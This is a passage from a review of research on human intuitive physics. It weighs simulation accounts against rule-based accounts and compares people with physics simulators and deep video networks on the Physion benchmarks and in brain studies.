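For example, a sphere directly above the hole might have h = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, which gives the joint event a rating of 72%. A person who always included the cannonball would rate "grass" at 73%, which is consistent because it is not lower than the joint rating. With s = 0.87, the rating for "grass" falls to 64%, 8 points below the joint event. If the sphere starts well over the grass, with a and b both at 0.95, the joint event is rated at 76% and "grass" at 95%, so there is no fallacy.

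To test the model, Bass and colleagues showed 60 new people 15 scenes, which combined five starting positions for the sphere with three paths for the cannonball. People rated the probability of both events happening, the probability of grass alone, and the probabilities h, a and b. The researchers put people's ratings of h, a and b into the formulas and adjusted only s, which fit best at 0.87.

Averaged over all 15 scenes, people rated the joint event 5.9 points lower than grass alone, so they did not commit the fallacy overall. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated the joint event 9.0 points higher. The model predicted this pattern well. Its differences between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with people's, and its ratings of grass alone had a correlation of 0.94. The value of s could mean that 87% of people always simulated the cannonball or that everyone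 did so 87% of the time.

Despite the high correlation, the model's typical error was 13 points, which is more than the fallacy it was meant to explain. With s at 0.87, 13 points is also the largest fallacy the formulas allow, a maximum reached when a hit is certain and there is no chance of grass without one. People also committed the fallacy at some starting positions where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues think other processes, such as attention to conspicuous objects, probably contribute.

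The experiment also used people's ratings for the component probabilities instead of running a physics engine. Someone who predicted landings by rules of thumb and sometimes forgot the cannonball would give the same answers. The results are therefore good evidence that people leave things out, but weaker evidence that they simulate what remains.

The tower scenes from 2020 are hard to explain with this account. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues told people with every picture that the red block might be heavy or light, so both questions drew attention to it. Partial simulation, as Bass and colleagues describe it, would not predict a fallacy there unless people left out the block's weight despite the reminder.

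### Objections to simulation as a general theory

The conjunction fallacy is part of a broader case against simulation. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2014) accept that people sometimes simulate but argue that simulation plays only a small part in physical reasoning.

One of their objections is the amount of computation that simulation requires. Someone who puts several objects in a box, closes it and shakes it knows that the objects are still inside. To simulate this, the mind would have to follow every collision, and the work would grow with the number of objects. The single rule that things stay in a closed container gives the answer at once.

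Incomplete knowledge is another problem for the simulation account. A physics engine needs a full description of the starting scene, at some level of detail. People can tell that an eel in a closed tank will stay in the tank without knowing how eels swim. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of a lost suitcase that turns up at the wrong airport, battered but still locked. Its owner can be sure that a shirt packed inside is still there, although nobody knows what happened to the suitcase on the way.

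An experiment on bouncing balls supports the idea that people use such rules. Participants watched a ball on a table with obstacles and said which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation predicted their answers well in most scenes. But when the layout meant that every possible path reached the same target first, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

*Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that raise two further objections. A simulation has to keep track of every object, since each one can affect the others. The researchers showed 100 people unstable towers of ten coloured blocks and asked which of four heaps each tower would become. The three wrong heaps had missing, extra, recoloured or differently shaped blocks. People chose correctly on an average of 6.33 of 14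 questions, compared with 3.5 for guessing. They did best when three blocks were missing (69% correct) and worse than guessing when a block had changed shape (19%).

This is surprising if people simulate each tower in full, but the task does not test simulation alone. The tower stayed on the screen, so people could have identified many of the wrong heaps by counting blocks, without imagining any fall. They may have failed to do so because they paid little attention to individual blocks. People could also judge that a tower will fall from the first moments of a rough simulation, before the blocks come to rest.

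The other experiment tested the order of events. A simulation moves all objects forward together, so whichever event happens first in the scene should usually happen first in the simulation. Sixty people saw the first two seconds of scenes in which, for example, two balls rolled down separate sets of ramps, and predicted which would reach the ground first. On average, they were right on 4.77 of 12 questions, significantly below the 6 expected from guessing. The researchers had designed the scenes to mislead people by making the eventual loser look faster or further ahead when the clip stopped.

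Random noise in a simulation could lower people's accuracy towards chance, but not consistently below it. People seem to have relied on which ball was ahead. When asked how they solved the problems, 35 of the 60 people described rules and only 8 described simulation or visualising.

People's success also varies between problems that involve the same physics. They are good at placing a bucket to catch a weight cut loose from a pendulum but bad at drawing the weight's path. They make basic errors about balance beams, although a beam with weights on it obeys the same laws as a tower of blocks. Davis and Marcus argue that position noise can't account for the balance-beam errors.

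Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, largely accept this point, although Battaglia and Tenenbaum had helped to create the 2013 model. In five experiments on balance beams, neither rules nor simulation alone explained people's predictions. The researchers propose that people choose the method with the greater value:

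value = expected usefulness of the answer − cost of working it out

On this account, people use a simple rule if it is nearly as accurate as simulation and takes much less effort. When the researchers changed the mix of problems, people changed how much they relied on each method, as the account predicts. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also combines simulation with simple rules, because simulation alone doesn't fully explain people's answers in some demanding or unfamiliar situations.

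### How much the theory can absorb

Given these replies, it is unclear whether any result could now count against the simulation account. Researchers can add noise to positions, forces, collisions or gravity. An abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* suggests further shortcuts, including partial simulation and a limit on how many objects a person simulates at once. Partial simulation could even explain the reversed order of events. If people simulated only the first few moments and then chose whichever ball was ahead, they would also score below chance on scenes designed to mislead.

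Davis and colleagues argue that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until its supporters can specify which problems people solve by simulation. This criticism is fair for the broad claim that people have a physics engine in their heads, but less fair for the specific models. Huang and Liu took the spread in their gravity model from a separate task, so the model could have failed to match the stability ratings. Bass and colleagues used one adjustable number to predict where the fallacy would and would not appear, and some of those predictions failed.

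Partial simulation also predicts, without new parameters, that the fallacy should disappear if the question about the grass mentions the cannonball in passing, because people should then always simulate the cannonball. To test the effort-based account, researchers would have to measure the effort of simulating a scene separately, for instance from response times. Otherwise, they could choose whatever value made the model fit.

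### Deep networks and the two errors

None of these studies tested a deep network on the height illusion or the conjunction fallacy. Li and colleagues had found in 2016 that people were more likely than the team's network to wrongly expect tall towers to fall, but the taller towers also had more blocks, so height alone may not explain the difference.

*Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024) reports a closer test using single objects. Adults and children judged whether an object tilted at the edge of a table would fall onto the table or to the ground. A simple classifier, trained on the frozen features of ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, made the same judgement. People underestimated the tilt at which objects would fall to the ground, while the classifier overestimated it.

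In one comparison, two objects had different heights but the same centre of mass and base. Adults and children correctly treated them alike, but the network did not show this pattern. People's answers seem to have depended on the centre of mass, not overall height. A simulation with noisy gravity would also give the same result for both objects, because they topple at the same tilt.

A network could break the same rule for joint events that people break, because it typically calculates a separate number for each question and nothing forces its figure for "hit and grass" to be lower than its figure for "grass". Training on true outcomes pushes both figures towards the real frequencies, which obey the rule, so any violations should be small and scattered. If such a network made the error mainly when the sphere was above the hole, as people do, explaining the human pattern would not require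 simulation, partial or complete.

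## One simulator against nine networks across seven kinds of scene

Researchers usually fitted simulation models to one kind of scene at a time, such as block towers, bouncing balls or poured liquids, and made different assumptions about the physics engine each time. A model that gets new noise settings for every kind of scene could fit almost any set of answers. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether one simulator with one set of noise values could predict people's answers for seven kinds of scene, including kinds left out of the fitting. They also tested nine deep networks on the same scenes, which were adapted from the Physion benchmark.

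### The Physion benchmark

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses one question for very different physical events. Each clip contains a red object and a yellow object, and the question is whether the two will touch before everything comes to rest. The answer depends on the event being tested. For example, the red object may reach the yellow one only if a stack falls over or a bowl fails to hold a ball.

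Bear and colleagues made 150 test clips for each of eight kinds of scene, half of them ending in contact. They recruited 800 people, 100 for each kind of scene, and showed them the first 1.5 seconds of each clip before asking them to answer yes or no to whether it would end in contact.

They also tested two kinds of network. A video network turns the frames into internal features and predicts the features of later frames. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these features into the probability that the answer is "yes". A graph network instead receives the true position and velocity of every object, with each object represented as a cloud of particles. It calculates how neighbouring particles affect one another, moves them all a short step, and repeats. The answer is "yes" if the red and yellow objects' particles are close enough at the end. A graph network is therefore a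 deep network that simulates, but it learns its physics from exact recordings of moving particles.

The table compares people with DPI, one of the graph networks, and with the video network that had the highest average.

| Kind of scene | People | Graph network | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes: chains of collisions | 69.3% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
| Support: stacks that may fall | 76.3% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
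| Collide: pairs of objects that may hit | 80.9% | 85.0% | 68.1% |
| Contain: objects in containers | 76.7% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Drop: falling and bouncing | 74.4% | 75.5% | 61.4% |
| Link: objects attached to others | 64.3% | 65.7% | 59.2% |
| Roll: rolling and sliding | 88.3% | 78.9% | 61.6% |
| Drape: cloth over objects | 67.8% | 55.6% | 60.8% |

Bear and colleagues report that people were 71% accurate overall, although the paper's figures for people on the eight kinds of scene average 75%. The graph network averages 71% and the video network 64%.

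The video networks had not learned to simulate in any useful way, since the logistic regression did no better with their predicted features than with only the features of the frames they had seen. Networks that represent objects separately generally did better than others trained on the same clips, but none came close to people. Newer video encoders, including the one that Li and colleagues tested in 2026, have closed most of the gap with people after training on clips of every kind.

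On about 10% of the clips, at most a third of people were right. In many of these, something hid the important objects, or a tiny change in the starting positions would have reversed the outcome, as with a balanced tower. The graph networks' answers to these clips did not correlate with people's. Bear and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the learned simulations might bring the networks' answers closer to people's.

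They also retrained the models without the kind of scene used in the test. The video networks' accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The graph networks' accuracy fell somewhat more, but the drop was still small compared with their overall accuracy.

Training on a single kind of scene worked less well. DPI could predict collisions and rolling after training on almost any kind, but it had trouble with dominoes, stacks and cloth unless it had trained on them.

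### Whether and where the target touches the zone

Wang and colleagues kept the seven kinds of scene with rigid objects and left out cloth. They replaced the yellow object with a yellow zone on the ground and cut the clips to 450 milliseconds. In half the scenes, the target would touch the zone within the next two seconds, and in the rest it never would.

In the first experiment, 350 people, 50 for each kind of scene, judged whether the target would touch the zone. They were right 81% of the time overall, from 74% for rolling to 84% for dominoes. Rolling had been the easiest kind of scene in Physion, so changing the clips and the question evidently affected what people found hard. People agreed closely about which scenes would end in contact (split-half reliability 0.94).

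In the second experiment, another 245 people placed a disk where they expected the target to touch the zone first. Wang and colleagues used the 401 scenes in which the target touched the zone and nothing hid the point of contact. For each scene, they measured the distance from people's average placement to the true point and divided it by the standard deviation of the placements. If the standard deviation is 10 cm and the average is 14 cm from the true point, the result is 1.4.

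The average over all scenes was 1.39. When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, the halves' average placements were only 0.50 apart. People therefore tended to miss the true point in the same direction.

### The simulator and its six noise values

Wang and colleagues built their simulator on Unity, a commercial game engine. It starts from the true three-dimensional scene and adds random errors, controlled by six numbers:

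- σx and σy set the typical error in an object's position along the two horizontal directions.
- κz sets how closely an object's simulated rotation about the vertical axis clusters around its true rotation.
- σm sets the typical error in an object's mass.
- σF sets the typical error in the strength of the push between colliding objects.
- κθ sets how closely the direction of that push clusters around the true direction.

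Noise increases with σ and decreases with κ. Unlike the 2013 tower model, this one has no unseen outside forces. Its collision noise matters most in scenes such as dominoes, where a small error in one impact can change all the later ones.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of each scene, each covering 2.5 seconds, and took the share that ended in contact as the model's prediction. They used a search program to look for the six values that brought these shares closest to the share of people who answered "yes". For example, if 14 of the 20 simulations (70%) end in contact and 60% of people say "yes", the error is 10 percentage points.

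They did this in two ways. In the first, they fitted the values to 20% of the scenes of every kind, 210 in total, and tested the simulator on the other 840. In the second, they fitted the values without one kind of scene, tested the simulator on that kind, repeated this for all seven kinds, and averaged the results.

| Measure | Fitted on all seven kinds | Tested on the kind left out |
|---|---|---|
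| Accuracy | 83% | 81% |
| Correlation with people's answers | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Distance from true contact point | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Distance from people's placements | 1.07 | 1.10 |

The simulator did almost as well on kinds of scene it had not been fitted to. For the location task, Wang and colleagues reused the noise values from the yes/no task, so the last two rows also test the simulator on a new question with new participants.

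They describe the simulator's correlation of 0.87 as only slightly below the noise ceiling of 0.94. If 0.94 is the correlation between two halves of the participants, the ceiling for averages over all participants is about 0.98, and the simulator leaves about a fifth of the explainable variance unexplained.

The simulator did less well on location. Its placements were closer to people's placements than the true contact points were (1.07 against 1.39), but they were about equally far from the true points, so the simulator reproduces only part of the error that people share.

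### Nine networks on the same scenes

The networks were of three types. DINO, MAE, R3M and ResNet encode single images. DFM and PixelNeRF encode images in a way that captures the scene's three-dimensional layout. For these six, Wang and colleagues trained a second network on Physion scenes to predict how the features change from frame to frame. MCVD, FitVid and TECO had learned to predict what comes next by training on Physion videos. For all nine, a logistic regression trained on true outcomes predicted the answer from the frozen features.

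None of the networks matched people's accuracy, and their answers correlated less well with people's than the simulator's did. When the researchers trained the networks without the kind of scene being tested, accuracy and correlation fell significantly for every network. Many were then only marginally better than chance.

A bias towards one answer might explain the 2016 failures on three-block towers, but it is less likely to be the whole explanation here. A constant bias would have left much of the correlation with people intact, but the correlations also fell.

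For the location task, the logistic regression gave a probability for each square of a 16 × 16 grid laid over the image. The networks were again less accurate than the simulator and did worse on the kind of scene left out, but most stayed above chance. They had apparently learned something about where objects go that carried over to new scenes.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator received the three-dimensional scene, whereas the networks had to work from pixels. A network might therefore fail because it misjudged where the objects were, even if it could have predicted their motion from the right positions.

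Leaving out one kind of scene also affected the networks and the simulator differently. A network trained without dominoes had no examples of how they knock one another over. The simulator lost only the human answers about dominoes, which the researchers would otherwise have used to estimate its noise. It already had the physics of dominoes, and Physion's scenes came from a simulator built on the same game engine. With no noise, it should predict nearly every scene of any kind correctly without any fitting.

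The simulator's 81% accuracy on new kinds of scene is therefore not evidence that it learned general physics. The correlation of 0.87 is more informative, because the noise that suited six kinds of scene could have been too strong or too weak for the seventh. But the correlation would be less impressive if many other noise values worked about as well, as neighbouring values did in the 2013 study. Testing the simulator with a wide range of noise values would show whether they do.

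The measure of how closely each model matched people also favoured the simulator, because its noise values came from human answers, while the networks' logistic regressions were trained on true outcomes. The researchers could have trained each regression on human answers instead, but they would then have needed people to judge the training clips.

To partly address the difference in input, Wang and colleagues trained another model, a simple weighted sum of the objects' true position, rotation, size, shape and velocity when the clip stopped. It predicted contact fairly well after training on all seven kinds of scene, but it did not generalise to a kind left out of training, so accurate information about the scene was evidently not enough for generalisation.

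However, a weighted sum is a poor way to use that information. A ball moving left will approach a zone on its left and move away from one on its right, so the effect of its velocity depends on where the zone is. A sum that gives velocity a fixed weight can't express this. The same limitation could affect the networks' results, because a logistic regression also takes a weighted sum of their features. Some networks may have contained useful information that the regression could not extract.

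The regressions may also explain why leaving out a kind of scene lowered the video networks' accuracy so little in Physion. Bear and colleagues had a separate set of 1,000 labelled clips of each kind for training the regressions. If they left a kind out of a network's training but still used that kind's labelled clips for the regression, the test was much easier than the one in 2024. The video networks also had less accuracy to lose, since they averaged between 52% and 64%.

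### Tests with more equal inputs

A fair test would give both models the same view of the scene, fit both to the same answers, and either build knowledge of physics into both or have both learn it from the same examples. No study has done all three, but several have done one.

Like the simulator, the graph networks in Physion received the true scene, but they had to learn the physics. They came close to human accuracy and lost little when tested on a kind of scene left out of training. Their answers depended only on whether the two objects' particles ended up close together, without help from a trained regression. A model can therefore learn physics that carries over to new kinds of scene, at least from exact recordings of every particle's motion. Wang and colleagues did not test graph networks but planned to.

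The alternative is to make the simulator work from images. Zhang and colleagues did this for block towers in 2016, and Wang, Gothoskar and colleagues (2025), in *From pixels to physics*, extended it to many of Physion's scenes. Their model infers a range of possible object positions from the images and passes this uncertainty on to the simulation, so the noise in position comes from the visual input. They report that it captured people's successes as well as their errors. Their one-page abstract gives no numbers, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model loses by working from images.

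*PhysMind* (2026) applies a similar approach to newer networks. It compares a simulation built from a video with vision-language models that answer from the video directly. In four of five published examples, both vision-language models predicted contact and the simulation did not. The study also tested the vision-language models with colour markings that stayed on the two objects throughout the clip, which helps to separate errors in physical prediction from failures to track the right objects.

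Objects can also have properties, such as mass, that a single image doesn't show. The 2024 simulator received each object's true mass with some noise added. *Physion++*, a 2023 successor to Physion, instead requires viewers to infer such properties from how objects move. Networks with standard training did not learn to do this. All the models tested were much less accurate than people, and their predictions correlated poorly with people's answers.

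Wang's (2024) dissertation, *Learning structured representations for generalization in the physical world*, includes the seven-scene study as a chapter in preparation for publication. No journal version seems to have appeared since, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer networks.

### Stability signals in the brain

If people use one general simulator, some part of the brain might respond similarly to instability across kinds of scene. Pramod and colleagues tested this in 2022 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. They scanned 13 people and used towers only to locate the brain regions to study. These regions, in the frontal and parietal lobes, were more active when people judged which way a tower would fall than when they compared the numbers of blue and yellow blocks.

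The main experiment used photographs of objects and people in stable or unstable positions. Participants did not have to judge stability. The researchers compared the patterns of activity within each brain region. If a region has a general signal for instability, its pattern for an unstable object should resemble its pattern for an unstable person more than its pattern for a stable person.

The frontal and parietal regions showed this similarity. A region lower in the brain that helps to recognise objects distinguished stable from unstable scenes within each kind, but its patterns did not carry over between objects and people. To check whether the frontal and parietal signal for physical instability reflected danger in general, the researchers also used photographs of people in danger from animals. The signal did not carry over to these photographs.

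The same regions were more active for unstable scenes than for stable ones. Pramod and colleagues suggest that an unstable scene gives the brain more motion to simulate. People also rated the unstable scenes as more interesting. But they rated the dangerous animal scenes as more interesting than the safe ones too, and those did not produce the same increase in activity.

These results fit the idea of a general simulator, but a brain could also recognise instability in many kinds of scene without simulating what happens next. The differences in activity were also modest (p = 0.02 for objects and p = 0.04 for people).

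Pramod and colleagues contrast the brain's general signal with their convolutional network, whose probes had failed to transfer between kinds of scene. This comparison is limited because the network had no training on stability, the researchers read its features only from the last layer before its final answer, and they had just 28 photographs each of objects and people. With so few photographs, a score near chance has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a weak ability to generalise.

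Other brain studies have found signals that carry over between scenes. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, reported signals for an object's mass that stayed similar across different materials and kinds of motion. Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, recorded from electrodes in the parietal lobes of two people with paralysis, one of whom watched videos in which a rolled or thrown object hit or missed another object.

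The researchers trained a classifier on the recordings from one kind of video to tell hits from misses, then tested it on the other kind. It succeeded from about 300 milliseconds before contact when trained on rolled objects, and from about 400 milliseconds when trained on thrown ones. The cells that contributed most had also been more active during physical tasks and videos than during comparison ones.

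This is more direct evidence of prediction than a response to an unstable photograph, but it comes from one person. The object was also already moving towards or past its target, so the brain could have predicted the outcome by extending the object's path. A chain of dominoes would be a harder test, because the first domino never moves towards the final target.

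## A video network that matches human accuracy but makes other mistakes

The video networks tested on Physion in 2021 were much less accurate than people, so many of their errors had to differ from people's. Comparing errors is more informative when a network is about as accurate as people. Li and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with people clip by clip on Physion, where the network was 73.2% accurate and people were 74.2%.

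### What V-JEPA 2 learns

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how they trained the network on more than a million hours of video without labels. A program cuts each video into small blocks, 16 × 16 pixels across and two frames long, and hides some of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into features, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the features of the hidden blocks. The training penalty is the size of the difference between the predicted features and those that a slowly updated copy of the encoder calculates from the full video. (Without a safeguard like the slow copy, the encoder could bring the penalty to zero by giving every video the same features.)

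V-JEPA 2 predicts features instead of pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and still learn the path of a moving object.

Li and colleagues compared the video network with two other encoders of the same size, about 300 million weights each. VideoMAEv2 also learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, but it reconstructs the pixels. DINOv2 learns from single images, so it processed each frame separately.

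None of these encoders directly predicts whether two objects will touch, so Li and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a probe, a small four-layer network, to predict this from its features. The training set had about 8,000 labelled Physion clips, and the probes received eight frames from the first 1.5 seconds of each. The researchers trained eight probes per encoder, which differed only in their random starting weights, or seeds, and took the majority vote as the network's answer. For people, they took the majority vote of the roughly 100 answers to each clip that Bear and colleagues had collected.

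| Encoder | Accuracy on training clips | Accuracy on test clips | Disagreement with human majority | Kappa with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 90.6% | 73.2% | 26.4% | 0.48 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 85.4% | 67.7% | 30.0% | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 92.0% | 66.9% | 30.2% | 0.40 |

Li and colleagues measured how much people agree with each other by repeatedly splitting them into two random halves and comparing the halves' majority votes. The halves disagreed on 4.8% of clips, a kappa of 0.91. The kappa between two halves of V-JEPA 2's probes was 0.80. The researchers conclude that the network and people reach similar accuracy by different strategies, and that the network probably relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next.

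### Crowds and individuals

The human accuracy of 74.2% is for an average person, but the human kappa of 0.91 measures agreement between two crowds of about 50 people. Individual slips mostly cancel out in a crowd's vote, so two crowds agree far more often than two people do.

A crowd's majority answer is also more accurate than its members' individual answers. Li and colleagues don't give the majority's accuracy, but they describe the hardest fifth of clips as those on which fewer than half of people were right, so the majority must have been right about the other 80%. This fits the original Physion data, in which Bear and colleagues found that 10% of clips misled most people and that between one and two thirds of people were right on another 22%.

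Comparing accuracy on the hardest fifth of clips with accuracy on the rest shows how far the network shares people's difficulties. On the hardest fifth, people averaged 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%. The figures below for the other clips are calculated from these and the overall accuracies.

| Judge | Clips that most people got right (80%) | Clips that most people got wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|
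| Average person | 85% | 31% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 79% | 50% |
| A network of equal accuracy with unrelated errors | 73% | 73% |

V-JEPA 2 scored almost 20 points more than people on the hardest clips. Li and colleagues emphasise this result but rightly don't take it as a sign of better physical reasoning. They chose these clips because people fail on them, so nearly any other judge would do better. A network whose errors were unrelated to people's would have scored about 73%. V-JEPA 2 scored 23 points less, so a good part of what makes these clips hard for people also makes them hard for the network.

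By the same figures, an average person agrees with the majority on 85% of the clips that the majority gets right and 69% of those it gets wrong, or about 82% of all clips. V-JEPA 2 agreed with the majority on 73.6%, about 8 points less than an average person. This is a fairer comparison than the one with half of the crowd, which gave a much larger gap of 22 points.

The network's agreement with people is also only modestly above chance. Two judges with accuracies of about 74% and 80% and independent errors would agree on 64% of clips. Geirhos and colleagues calculate kappa from right/wrong scores. By that method, kappa would be about 0.26 between V-JEPA 2 and the human majority, and about 0.85 between two halves of the crowd. The published kappa of 0.48 is higher because it comes from yes/no answers.

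So the main finding still holds. V-JEPA 2 makes different mistakes from people more often than an average person does, but comparing 26.4% with 4.8% overstates the difference.

### Do the networks share a strategy?

Li and colleagues also argue that the three networks share a strategy that people don't use. The kappa of 0.80 can't support this, because it compares V-JEPA 2 with itself. Different networks agreed with each other on roughly 72% to 77% of clips, close to the 73.6% on which V-JEPA 2 agreed with people.

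The overlap in errors is better evidence. On average, any two networks both misjudged 41% of the clips that at least one of them got wrong. For a network and the human majority, the figure was 26%. Some of this difference is because the majority makes fewer errors, which limits the possible overlap. If errors were independent, the figures would have been about 18% and 14%. The networks seem to share more errors with one another than with people, but all three had probes of the same design, trained on the same clips with the same labels. That could produce common errors even if the encoders had little in common.

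Another test used 37 measurements of each scene, such as the number of distracting objects and the speed of the target. For each judge, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to predict which clips the judge would get right. They treated the weights as a sign of the judge's strategy and compared them between judges using cosine similarity, which is 1 for sets of weights in the same proportions and averages 0 for unrelated sets. The networks' weights had similarities of 0.60 to 0.75 with one another and 0.27 to 0.34 with people's.

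The similarity with people was not statistically significant, but it was borderline, since the correlation between two random lists of 37 weights would fall outside the range from −0.32 to 0.32 only about 5% of the time. The human figures are therefore weak evidence that the strategies have nothing in common. The fingerprints also describe only which scenes a judge finds easy, and two judges could find the same scenes easy for different reasons.

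### Linking, dominoes and rolling

V-JEPA 2 and people had their successes on different kinds of scene.

| Kind of scene | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 | People | V-JEPA 2 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 72.7% | 60.7% | 63.8% | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 76.0% | +4.8 |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 75.5% | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 77.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% | +3.5 |
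| Falling objects | 69.7% | 66.4% | 66.2% | 74.0% | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 55.5% | 61.1% | 67.7% | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 44.8% | 57.5% | 68.7% | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 87.7% | −11.8 |

There are only 150 clips of each kind, so each network accuracy has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also caution that, for rolling, the results for some clips in which an object meets a ledge depend on how the program rendered the scene. They therefore treat the 11.8-point gap as a description of this set of clips, not as evidence that the network handles gravity badly.

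They interpret the overall pattern to mean that the network does well on scenes a viewer can judge from geometry, while people do better on scenes that require following a chain of causes. Dominoes fit this interpretation because a domino in the middle of a row has not moved when the clip stops, so its present motion doesn't indicate what it will do.

Linked objects fit less well. Li and colleagues count them among the geometric scenes, but they also say DINOv2 scored poorly on them because the order of events is critical. Towers also fit less well, since they are the standard example of a task that people solve by simulation, and V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as people on them.

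The low scores on dominoes may also be partly due to the probes. The best video network of 2021 averaged 66% on these clips, 8 points more than V-JEPA 2, although the older network did worse overall. A single probe used for all eight kinds of scene might work poorly on one of them.

### Trying to predict the disagreements

If the network uses only the visible scene while people simulate the future, their answers should differ most when the correct answer depends on what happens after the clip stops. Li and colleagues tested this with 89 measurements of each scene. Of these, 66 described objects and motion that a viewer could observe, and 23 described later events, such as when contact occurred and how many collisions led to it.

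Several programs were trained to predict the difference between the share of people and the share of probes that answered "yes". The best program had an R² of −0.32 with the visible measurements on clips outside its training set, worse than predicting the average for every clip. With the later events, R² was 0.29.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measurements of later events are tied to the correct answer. Suppose that people and the network both judged by visible cues, but people leaned towards "yes". People would then make extra errors on clips without contact, and many of their disagreements with the network would occur on those clips. A record of when contact occurred would predict those disagreements even if nobody had simulated anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge the tie and call the result suggestive.

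A negative R² can result from fitting too many measurements to too few clips, so it does not rule out useful information in the visible scene. When the task was only to rank clips by how likely the network and people were to diverge, the visible measurements scored 0.63 and the later events 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

In 3.2% of clips, the two objects were already touching when the clip stopped. The network and people disagreed on 10.5% of these, compared with 26.8% of the rest. But 3.2% of 1,200 clips is about 38, so the lower figure amounts to four disagreements. These clips are also easy, so the network and people would both make few errors on them and seldom disagree. Among the clips that did require prediction, disagreement was almost unrelated to how far ahead the viewer had to predict (a correlation of −0.07). If people ran a simulation that accumulated errors and the network did not,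 longer predictions should have produced more disagreement.

The study also did not include a noisy simulator. Including one would show whether a model that actually simulates agrees with the human majority more than 73.6% of the time, and whether it fails on the same fifth of the clips.

### Physion++ and hidden properties

As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Physion++, where the outcome depends on hidden properties such as mass or friction. V-JEPA 2 was 70.4% accurate. Its disagreement with people was 50.1%, up from 27.0% on the original Physion under the same procedure.

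The human answers on this set are much noisier. *Physion++* reports that people were right only about 60% of the time, and that the answers from two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.37. Fifty people judged each property and each saw 32 of its 192 clips, so a typical clip has only about eight answers. If the underlying opinions are normally distributed, two halves with that correlation would have different majority answers on about 38% of clips. Even a model that matched people's true average opinion would disagree with the majority of the eight answers on about 24% of clips.

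Noise therefore accounts for much of the rise, but not all of it. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 60% and independent errors would disagree on 46% of clips, so there is no sign that the network shares people's errors on Physion++.

V-JEPA 2's accuracy is notable because the best video network in the 2023 study scored only 57%. The clips come in pairs that look identical when the part to be judged begins, but they end differently because of a property such as an object's weight. V-JEPA 2 may have inferred such properties from the earlier motion, which people mostly failed to do, or it may have found some other cue that correlates with them.

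### Familiar kinds of scene only

Li and colleagues trained the probes on clips of every kind of scene in the test, and Bear and colleagues had generated the training and test clips from the same settings. People had only ten practice clips with feedback. V-JEPA 2's accuracy of 73.2% therefore can't be compared with the 2024 results, in which networks lost much of their accuracy on kinds of scene left out of training. Nobody seems to have tested V-JEPA 2 in that way.

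The probes were 17 points less accurate on test clips than on training clips, even though both sets contained the same kinds of clips, so the probes had partly memorised their training examples. Some of the errors that look unlike people's may come from these memorised details. Changing only the starting weights changed about 16% of a V-JEPA 2 probe's answers.

### Where motion appears inside the encoder

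A probe may make mistakes because the encoder lacks some physical information or because the probe doesn't use it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such information by training a separate, simple probe on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2.

Joseph and colleagues used 392 short videos of a ball rolling in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way up the network. At the same depth, other probes' accuracy at telling possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes, jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The researchers compare this with the primate visual system,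 where speed signals also appear before general signals for direction.

To find out what the layers at this depth contribute, the researchers disabled attention between blocks that were close together in time or space. Attention is the operation by which the features of one block draw on those of others.

| Attention blocked | Direction of the ball (R²) | Possible or impossible event | Object recognition in photographs |
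|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between blocks close in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Close in both time and space, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Both kinds of interference hurt the two physical tasks but had little effect on object recognition. After the first, direction was still easy to read but the judgement of impossible events was no better than guessing, so having the direction available was evidently not enough for detecting them. After the second, direction had almost disappeared, yet the judgement of impossible events stayed somewhat above chance.

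Joseph and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the geometry of the features. They argue that the encoders build a separate representation for each task, whereas a physics engine stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every question. The combinations of features that carry direction overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events by only 7% to 13%, about as much as random combinations would.

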